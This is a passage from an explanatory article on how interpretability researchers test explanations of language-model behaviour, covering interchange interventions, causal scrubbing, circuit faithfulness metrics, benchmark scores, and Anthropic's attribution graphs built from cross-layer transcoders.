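Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues got at most 65 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, using the best method on the best layer, and results no better than chance in Gemma-2 2B. For multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, they tested the hypothesis that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Swapping the position produced the predicted answer in 91 to 100 per cent of cases in the best layers of three models.

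High accuracy is good evidence that the features play the proposed role on the kind of prompt tested. This evidence doesn't cover the model's mistakes, because Mueller and colleagues kept only examples that the model had answered correctly before the swap. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the models may have no carry step or may store the carry in a form that the tested methods can't isolate. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers have to guess which hypotheses to test and may miss a structure that is there if they guess wrong.

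The choice of features also matters. Many explanations use features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break activations into many separate patterns without anyone specifying which ones. In the benchmark, swapping these features generally worked no better than swapping individual entries in the list of activations. The method that worked best searches for directions that match a given hypothesis, but researchers need the right hypothesis first.

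### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

In causal scrubbing, researchers replace a model's activations in every way that should leave its output unchanged if their explanation is correct, and then measure how much the model's performance suffers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

The post's example is a small network that receives three numbers and checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so part A's activations on these two inputs should be interchangeable. Part C's activation can come from any input.

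The full procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each part the hypothesis mentions, the researchers pick a random input that gives the same result at that step and use the part's activation from that input. They do the same for the parts that feed into it, choosing new inputs each time, until they reach the beginning of the network. For parts the hypothesis doesn't mention, they use activations from arbitrary inputs. A single run can therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. On the Dallas prompt, the activation for the "Texas" step could come from a question about Houston, and the answer should still be "Austin".

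Redwood Research prefers substituing activations from another input to replacing them with zeros or averages, which can put the model into a state it never normally reaches. An activation from another input has all the usual properties of activations in that part of the model. It lacks only a connection to the current prompt, which should not matter if the hypothesis is correct.

The post reports results on a scale from 0 per cent, the performance expected with randomly shuffled labels, to 100 per cent, the performance of the untouched model. One test used a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. An explanation that broadly described the model's three most important heads, and gave details of how two of them work, kept 88 per cent of the performance. Adding details about the third head reduced this to 72 per cent. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so it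 can be wrong in more ways.

The other test concerned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the model predicts "B". In the usual account, one head records which token came before each token, and an induction head uses this record to find what followed "A" last time. Earlier researchers had confirmed that removing induction heads made models worse at learning from context. But when Redwood Research scrubbed everything that a simple version of this account omits, a two-layer model kept only 35 per cent of its performance. The figure rose to 86 per cent after several additions to the account, such as that the head compares three consecutive tokens instead of one. Removing the heads had correctly shown that they were important, but the simple account of what they did was badly incomplete.

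It is hard to say how incomplete the explanation was. A few months later, one of the method's developers wrote that they had been wrong to think they could interpret these percentages. A score of 95 per cent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but nobody knew whether one with a much lower score was mostly right or useless. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later argued that explanations look bad under causal scrubbing because they are unimpressive, and that this helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Others have since used the method with some success, mainly on very small models. It can also miss errors, for example when two features always occur together in the data and the hypothesis names the wrong one.

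Geiger (2025) treats patching, causal scrubbing, interchange interventions and circuit analysis as applications of one theory, causal abstraction. In each, researchers make corresponding changes to a simple description of a computation and to the detailed network, then check whether the effects correspond. The methods differ in which changes researchers make and how many they make at once, so a description can do well in one test and poorly in another.

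### How much of the behaviour does it cover?

A high average can hide prompts to which the explanation doesn't apply at all. Suppose that removing a circuit lowers the score by 3.0 on average. It might lower the score by 3.0 on every prompt, or by 6.0 on half of them and not at all on the rest. Barez and colleagues measure this difference, under the heading of completeness, as

behavioural coverage = share of prompts on which intervening on the parts changes the score by at least τ

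where τ is the smallest change that the researchers consider meaningful. With τ = 1, coverage is 100 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. Someone who wants a particular answer explained needs to know which half it belongs to.

Researchers use two other measures when they replace the model's activations with a more readable approximation. Unexplained variance is the average squared error of the approximation, divided by how much the activations vary from prompt to prompt. Loss recovery is the recovery formula above, with the model's prediction error in place of the logit difference. The two measures can disagree because a small error in the activations may change the output a lot, and a large error may not change it at all.

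Different authors use "completeness" and "faithfulness" for different quantities, so readers need to be careful when comparing papers. The resulting numbers can be far apart, as they are in the invented circuit.

| Authors | Term | What they measure | Invented circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Faithfulness | Gap between the full model's score and the circuit's | 0.5 (0 is best) |
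| Mueller and colleagues | Faithfulness of a circuit | Recovery above the fully ablated baseline | 0.86 (1 is a perfect match) |
| Mueller and colleagues | Faithfulness of a hypothesis | Usually the share of swaps with the predicted output | Needs a swap experiment |
| Barez and colleagues | Attribution faithfulness | Agreement between importance scores and measured effects | Needs importance scores |
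| Wang and colleagues | Completeness | Gap that remains after removing the same parts from circuit and model | Needs further ablations |
| Barez and colleagues | Completeness | How much of the behaviour the parts account for | Needs results for each prompt |

A statement that a circuit is "87 per cent faithful" therefore means little without the formula and the type of ablation behind it.

### Do importance scores predict real effects?

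Before anyone can test a circuit, they have to find it. The direct way is to patch every connection in the model separately, but this takes a run of the model for each connection. Most methods estimate the effects instead:

estimated effect ≈ (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × slope

The slope measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in that activation. A computer can calculate the slopes for all connections together, so the computing time hardly grows with the number of connections. The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line. Where it doesn't, researchers can average the slope at several points between the two prompts, which is slower but more accurate.

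Attribution faithfulness measures how good such estimates are. Barez and colleagues propose calculating both the correlation between estimated and measured effects and the average size of the error, because either can mislead on its own. Suppose a method estimates a part's effect on three prompts as 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and the measured effects are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The correlation is perfect, but every estimate is twice the measured effect. Such estimates may be good enough for ranking parts, but not for determining how much a part contributed.

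The MIB benchmark compares whole methods for finding circuits. Researchers normally have to decide how many connections to keep, and a method can look better or worse depending on that choice. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by measuring recovery for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it, and drawing a curve through the results. They then calculate two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
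- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 1 means that the circuit behaves exactly like the full model. Lower is better.

A circuit gets a high CPR by doing the task well, which isn't the same as explaining the model. On the GPT-2 task, one method reached a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2 2B, so its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the whole model did, relative to the baseline. The circuits presumably left out parts that weaken the model's preference for that name. An explanation of why the model answered as it did should include those parts, so CMD is the more relevant score.

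The best methods do very well on CMD for simple tasks. On the GPT-2 task, they score between 0.01 and 0.03 in four models, while random circuits score about 0.7. On harder school science questions, the best result for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18. Patching each connection exactly should be the most accurate method, but it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where the estimates reached 0.01. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

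None of these comparisons has a known right answer, so the benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a particular circuit. On that model, the best method scored a real connection above a false one about 81 per cent of the time, while exact patching did so only 28 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Methods with nearly perfect CMD scores on other models made many mistakes on this one, where researchers could check which connections were real.

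A competition later in 2025 brought modest progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Combining several methods raised the best CPR on the GPT-2 task in GPT-2 Small from 2.30 to 2.43. CMD had little room left to improve on that task. No team submitted results for the hardest science questions.

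The benchmark was built to rank methods, and it does that well. But its scores are averages over tasks that the model performs with at least 75 per cent accuracy, and most of the tasks have very short answers. A CMD of 0.01 on a task doesn't mean the method would explain 99 per cent of randomly chosen answers, or even 99 per cent of the answers within that task.

### Would the explanation come out the same again?

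If the same method gives a different explanation each time someone runs it, at least some of those explanations are probably wrong or incomplete. To measure stability, Seth and colleagues find a circuit twice, using different random samples of the same task, and calculate the overlap:

overlap = parts in both circuits ÷ parts in either circuit

Two circuits of 20 parts that share 15 have 25 distinct parts between them, so their overlap is 15/25 = 0.6. Barez and colleagues also vary the method's settings and divide the difference between the best and worst results by the average. A low value means the finding doesn't depend on one lucky choice of settings.

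For explanations of single answers, paraphrases are probably the most relevant check. Someone who asks for "the capital of the state that Dallas is in" should get "Austin" for much the same reasons as before. Barez and colleagues measure a part's effect on several versions of a prompt and calculate

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect ÷ average squared effect)

If the effect is 3 for every version, consistency is 1. If the effects are 4 and 2, it is 0.9. If they are 3 and −3, it is 0, because the part helps the answer in one wording and hurts it in the other. A low value may also mean that the model processes the two wordings differently, in which case the explanation can be right for the original prompt without applying to the paraphrase.

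Unstable parts can also make a circuit less accurate. One team in the 2025 competition noticed that some connections seemed to help the model on certain samples of a task and hurt it on others, and removed them as one of several changes to the method. The team's CMD scores were among the best on most of the tasks they entered, but their score on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.45, worse than the best older method's 0.09. Stability is a useful check, but it doesn't catch mistakes that a method makes every time.

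### Does the explanation help anyone?

An explanation can pass every test on the model and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Asking people whether they find it convincing doesn't settle the matter, since that only measures plausibility. Barez and colleagues instead measure what people can do with it:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

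debugging utility = P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

To measure explanation utility, researchers show people an explanation and ask them to predict what the model will do on new inputs. If 70 per cent of their predictions are right, compared with 55 per cent in a group that saw no explanation, the utility is 15 percentage points. The comparison group is essential because most people who know American geography would predict "Sacramento" for Oakland without learning anything about the model. Questions the model gets wrong, such as the Tampa question for Gemma, are more informative. To measure debugging utility, people propose a repair and researchers test whether it works.

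These tests can't replace the experiments on activations, because false explanations can help people too, as the highlighted punctuation did. A true explanation may also be too complicated for people to use.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and recorded how edits to the prompts changed them. AI agents predicted the effects of these edits, some with tools for reading the model's activations and others with only the transcript. Both groups predicted equally well, so the tools gave no measurable benefit. Human experts might have used the tools better, but showing that such tools are useful requires this kind of comparison.

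Studies often test whether people understand an explanation, which is easier than testing whether they can use it to predict or repair the model. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, asked 18 computer science students to use a website that describes circuits and other analyses in plain language. Even the novices answered 95 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly. This is good evidence that the students understood the website, but not that they could predict or repair the model.

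Many researchers who propose explanation methods don't test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched a large database for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254 (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). Only 253 of these had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, had tested their method on people.

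The true share is probably higher, because Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers, some of which may describe a human test only in the main text or in different words. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to just 7 per cent, but they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated a method with users. The two reviews cover different sets of papers, so we can't simply use one figure to correct the other, but both suggest that most papers lack such a test. Suh and colleagues also searched for work on explainable AI in general, and probably missed much of the work on circuits, because they looked for words like "interpretable" right next to "AI" or "machine learning".

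The 128 human tests varied a lot in quality. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they considered the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. Those questions measure plausibility, so fewer than 128 papers tested whether an explanation helps people predict or repair a model.

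## Can an explanation pass the tests and still be wrong?

An explanation can pass demanding tests and still be wrong. Some tests are so permissive that contradictory explanations pass, and others don't measure what the reader wants to know.

### Many explanations of one network

In a very small network, researchers can list every possible explanation and count how many pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then looked for explanations in the two ways interpretability researchers commonly use.

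One way to explain a model is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, keeping only interpretations that fitted the neuron's activations. Each perfect circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

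The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for its steps in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR. For example, an algorithm can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for each case in which only one input is 1. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways, including some for each algorithm, of assigning the steps to neurons so that every interchange intervention gave the predicted output. A researcher who tested only one of the algorithms would have had perfect results and no reason to suspect that the other did equally well.

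Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks at once, so one might hope that each task would have few explanations.

In GPT-2, two largely different explanations of the same behaviour can both pass a test. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that can do the indirect object task (continuing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary") with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections,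 or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 that appeared in either. Twenty searches with this penalty found circuits with only 11 connections in common, and twenty searches that differed only in their random starting points found circuits with 20 in common.

This doesn't show that GPT-2 has many separate mechanisms for this task, because the search rewarded circuits for choosing the right name, which is easier than behaving like the model. With a different search method, circuits from different random starts overlapped by at least 34 per cent when they had to match the model's whole output, but by as little as 6.4 per cent when they only had to get the task right.

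The few shared connections may also matter more than their number suggests. Three of them alone are enough to produce the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three is essential, because removing any one from the full model made almost no difference. But removing any two reduced accuracy from 100 to about 31 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Circuits that avoided all three worked well only when the search treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

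Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring that an explanation cover all of the network's states and that experiments justify each omission, but they leave open whether any realistic set of criteria would rule out all but one explanation.

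They also consider a more relaxed view, that several explanations are acceptable as long as each helps predict or control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour, but it isn't enough for someone refused a loan by a bank's model if one perfect circuit uses their postcode and another doesn't.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

Before swapping a step of the computation, researchers need a map of which activation patterns correspond to which steps. The simplest maps assign steps to individual neurons, while linear maps assign them to directions, which are weighted sums of neurons. But causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, doesn't limit how complicated the map can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, essentially any algorithm for a task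 can be matched to any network that solves it.

The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

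To see why this is enough, imagine a model that has only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin and Oakland with Sacramento. A researcher wants to show that it works out the state before naming the capital.

1. Each prompt produces different activations, so the activations reveal which prompt the model received.
2. A complicated enough map can therefore work out "Texas" from the activations for Dallas and put the result in a slot labelled "state". The map has computed the state, although the model never did.
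3. The researcher replaces "Texas" with the contents of the same slot for Oakland, "California", and runs the map backwards to turn the result into activations.
4. Some activations lead to the answer "Sacramento", and a flexible map can be built to return exactly those.
5. The model answers "Sacramento", as the hypothesis predicted.

With a different map, the same model would pass a test of the hypothesis that it first recalls the state's governor.

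The proof shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone would find one in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used the indirect object task and Pythia, a family of open language models. They hypothesised that the model works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. With flexible maps, 100 per cent of the swaps gave the predicted answer in models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The maps also worked, though less well, on two small trained models that can't do the task.

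Restricting researchers to linear maps helps a lot. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But a linear test could reject a correct explanation, because models may not store everything linearly, and researchers have found concepts that apparently aren't stored that way. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn some of the task. Nor does the restriction remove rival explanations, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 assignments by trying out sets of neurons, without training a map.

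A map can also be checked on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. A map that passed this test would deserve more trust, although the theorem doesn't establish which maps will work on new cases. The swap of "Texas" for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku is less open to this objection, because the features came from a general-purpose method and weren't trained to fit the two-step hypothesis.

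### A worse circuit can score higher

Researchers with several candidate circuits usually keep the one with the best faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this choice is wrong. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. On 100 prompts, they scored how closely each circuit's next-token probabilities matched the full model's. On another 100, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model (on one task, how often it gave an acceptable answer). They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher score did worse on the second set.

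They ran four well-known methods for finding circuits up to 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each connection from slopes, ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. The table shows the share of pairs of circuits that the score misranked. The number in brackets is the average loss in those pairs, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the higher score.

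| Method | Other connections replaced with activations from another prompt | Other connections set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The results in the first column are less serious than they look, because a loss of one or two points corresponds to one or two prompts in a test of 100. Many of these pairs were nearly tied, and another sample of prompts might have reversed some of them. The choice of ablation can cause much larger errors. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made random changes to a published circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete a range of years with a later year. The score misranked 4.4 per cent of the pairs when the ablation used activations from other prompts. When it used zeros, the score did worse than chance, misranking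 53.4 per cent at an average loss of about 26 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call context distortion. With the rest of the model ablated, a circuit receives inputs it wouldn't normally get. One circuit may perform better than another on these inputs for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the original signals at some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections where restoring the signals made the better circuit score higher, and the result held on new prompts. But they tried up to 50 sets per pair and already knew which circuit should score higher. The experiment is good evidence that distorted inputs contribute to the wrong rankings, but it doesn't give researchers a better score for cases where they don't already know the right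 ranking.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't help much either. On pairs from the four language-model tasks, scores based on logits misranked 16.4 per cent and scores based on the probabilities of particular answers misranked 17.6 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent for the main score. Isolating a circuit without distorting its inputs is still an open problem.

### Right answers and mistakes

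Suppose a model wrongly completes "John gave a drink to" with "John". A circuit that answers "Mary" on the same prompt can't explain the mistake, however well it scores on other prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that circuits fail to reproduce most of GPT-2's mistakes on this task. They tested the published circuit and circuits from three automatic methods, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts that it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong.

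An overall score hides this because the model made only 884 mistakes on 100,000 prompts. The published circuit reproduced 99.5 per cent of the right answers and 15.2 per cent of the wrong ones, so its overall agreement was

0.991 × 99.5 + 0.009 × 15.2 ≈ 98.7 per cent

The rarity of mistakes is only part of the cause. Mistakes made up 38 per cent of the examples used to find a circuit for Gemma-2 2B on difficult school science questions. A circuit with 1 per cent of the connections still reproduced 80.3 per cent of the right answers and only 54.4 per cent of the wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight in the search for a GPT-2 circuit, agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

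Another possible cause is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are almost equally likely, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with right answers where the two likeliest options were equally close. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of the connections reproduced 46.7 per cent of these right answers and 54.9 per cent of the mistakes, so it was unreliable on that task whenever two answers were close. For GPT-2, the gap between how often the circuits reproduced right answers and mistakes became smaller in some cases but never disappeared.

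Adding the missing parts worked better. Zhang and colleagues started from the published GPT-2 circuit and looked for attention heads at particular words that would help it reproduce the model's mistakes. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the 225 mistakes in a new test set, up from 14.2 per cent, while its agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Comparable random additions reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the mistakes. Raising the score of the repeated name, with the same drop in agreement on right answers, reproduced 20 per cent.

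The additions showed what had gone wrong in many cases. For 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes, the circuit went back to the right name when the researchers changed the information the added heads took from the object word, for example by substituting "snack" for "bone" in "gave a bone to". The object has no bearing on who receives it, but it apparently influenced which name GPT-2 chose. The published explanation leaves out the object, so nobody could have used it to diagnose these mistakes.

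A quarter of the mistakes remain unexplained, and the detailed analysis covers only one circuit on one task. The search also needs a collection of similar mistakes to learn from, which someone trying to explain a single strange answer may not have.

People often want an answer explained because it is wrong. Before relying on a circuit to explain such an answer, they should check that the circuit gives the same wrong answer when it runs alone. Even if it does, that doesn't prove the circuit makes the mistake for the same reason as the model.

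### Different data, wording or ablation

A circuit's score can depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They also retested the GPT-2 circuit that had originally scored 87 per cent. Other reasonable choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads, gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0.

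Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Neither average shows that the circuit differs from the model on both prompts. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

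Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method helps determine which question an experiment answers. Setting activations to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. The first experiment tests why GPT-2 answered with a name at all, and the second tests why it chose "Mary" over "John". Researchers can avoid some confusion by stating which question they mean, but Miller and colleagues acknowledge that several of the choices often have no clearly correct option.

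Changes that shouldn't matter can also produce a different circuit. When Chen and colleagues replaced only the names in the prompts, for example John and Mary with Alice and Bob, EAP selected different connections. ACDC's circuit depended on the arbitrary order in which it went through each layer's attention heads. Across repeated runs, 608 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 174 appeared in every circuit.

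A circuit also depends on which examples researchers group together as one task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit recovered 0.92 of the model's performance on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit recovered 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from the mixed examples recovered 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Anyone who believed the examples belonged to one task could have taken this as evidence of a single mechanism, but 15 per cent of the circuit's connections came only from the addition circuit, 55 per cent only from the box circuit and 28 per cent from both.

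Something similar may happen within ordinary tasks. The researchers varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether a circuit for one variant also worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits worked in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for recalling the first object in the prompt recovered 93% of the model's performance on that question, but only 27% when the question was about the eighth object.

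The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret, because a mechanism for the harder variant may contain the one for the easier variant. The 7 complete failures are stronger evidence of different mechanisms. Some variations made no difference, and all 9 pairs of repeated-sequence tasks worked in both directions.

The proposed remedy is to group the examples by which connections seem to matter for each, then find a separate circuit for every group. The method separated unrelated tasks cleanly. For the 7 pairs that had failed in both directions, it put the two variants largely into different groups, and in 4 of them the resulting circuits each clearly covered a different variant, compared with only 2 of the 7 for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, however, it wasn't consistently better than random grouping. It also relies on the same estimates of influence that researchers use to find circuits.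 Nobody has settled how to assign a new prompt to a group, which is necessary for knowing which circuit applies to a particular answer.

### Controls to report

Anyone who offers an explanation of a model's answer should report:

- **Random baselines.** How do random circuits of the same size score? If the researchers trained a map, how does the same kind of map do on an untrained model?
- **Rival hypotheses.** Which other algorithms or circuits did they test, and did any of them pass?
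- **Repeated searches.** How much do the circuits overlap when the random start or an arbitrary setting changes?
- **Held-out cases.** Does the explanation work on names, objects and facts that played no part in finding it?
- **Paraphrases.** Does it survive changes of wording that leave the question the same?
- **The answer itself.** Does the circuit alone give the model's actual answer on this prompt, even if it is wrong? How often does it do so for right answers and for mistakes, counted separately?
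- **The ablation.** What did the researchers replace the other activations with, why does that suit the question, and what happens with another choice?
- **Individual results.** How much do the scores vary from prompt to prompt?

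## How is a single answer traced through a model, and how often does it work?

Most searches for a circuit need a set of similar prompts, but someone who wants one answer explained often has only one prompt. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that works from a single prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that influenced one token of the output. Ameisen and colleagues explain and evaluate the method, mainly on a small 18-layer research model, and Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

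### Building a readable stand-in

Single neurons tend to mix unrelated concepts, so the method starts by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature belongs to one layer. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at that layer and becomes active only if the sum passes a threshold. An active feature contributes to the predicted MLP output of its own layer and every later layer.

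Training minimises

loss = squared error of the predicted MLP outputs + λ × penalty for active features

The squared error makes the transcoder accurate. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token, so people have fewer to examine, and λ sets the balance between the two. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token and a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on average and an error of 21.7 per cent.

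Researchers build a replacement model by replacing every MLP block with the transcoder's prediction and leaving the attention heads alone. Its errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, which made it harder. It also left out every token that the original got wrong, so the 50 per cent doesn't apply to the original's mistakes, which circuits are often bad at reproducing.

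A stand-in that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for an explanation. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the general one in two ways:

- **Error terms.** At every layer and token, they record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed list of numbers.
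- **Frozen attention.** They record how much each attention head took from each earlier token on this prompt and hold those amounts fixed. They do the same with the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the transcoder is any good. If the transcoder always predicted zero, the outputs would still match, because the error terms would contain the whole output of every MLP block. It matters much more how much of the computation runs through features rather than error terms, which nobody can interpret.

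### Calculating who influenced whom

With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is linear, so doubling the earlier feature's activation doubles its contribution. The graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight between the two. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. The weight itself is

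w(s→t) = sum over layers ℓ of d(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) · e(t)

Here d(s, ℓ) is the list of numbers that the source adds at layer ℓ, J(ℓ→t) describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry that list to the target, and e(t) is the pattern that activates the target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold, although part of that input may come from error terms.

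These edges cover only direct effects, but "Dallas" might affect "Austin" mainly through "Texas". To include indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight, then divide the weights of the edges into each node by their total so that they sum to 1. The table shows the result for a small graph with invented numbers.

| Input to | from "Dallas" | from "capital" | from "Texas" | from an error term |
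|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "Austin" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Call the full table of such numbers A. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix B adds them all up:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and (I − A)⁻¹ is the inverse of I − A. The shortcut on the right works for the same reason 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) when x is small. In the example, "Dallas" has a direct influence of 0.3 on "Austin" and an indirect influence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through "Texas", for a total of 0.7. "Capital" has an influence of 0.2, and the error term has one of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

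Because the calculation ignores minus signs, a feature that works against an answer counts as much as one that supports it. The Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a feature that becomes active just before the model outputs "Austin" and makes that word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues use B to calculate two scores for a graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the words of the prompt instead of from error terms, and it is 0.9 in the example. The completeness score measures how much of the direct input to the important nodes comes from something other than an error term, so it gives partial credit to paths that lead to an error term further back.

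One real graph, for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via" and the answer "telephone", had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Error terms made up only about a fifth of the input at a typical important node but accounted for 39 per cent of the influence, because small gaps compound along a path. If features supply 80 per cent of the input at each step, only 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) of the influence still comes from features after two steps. When the researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer, which makes the paths longer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78 but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

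### From a million edges to a diagram

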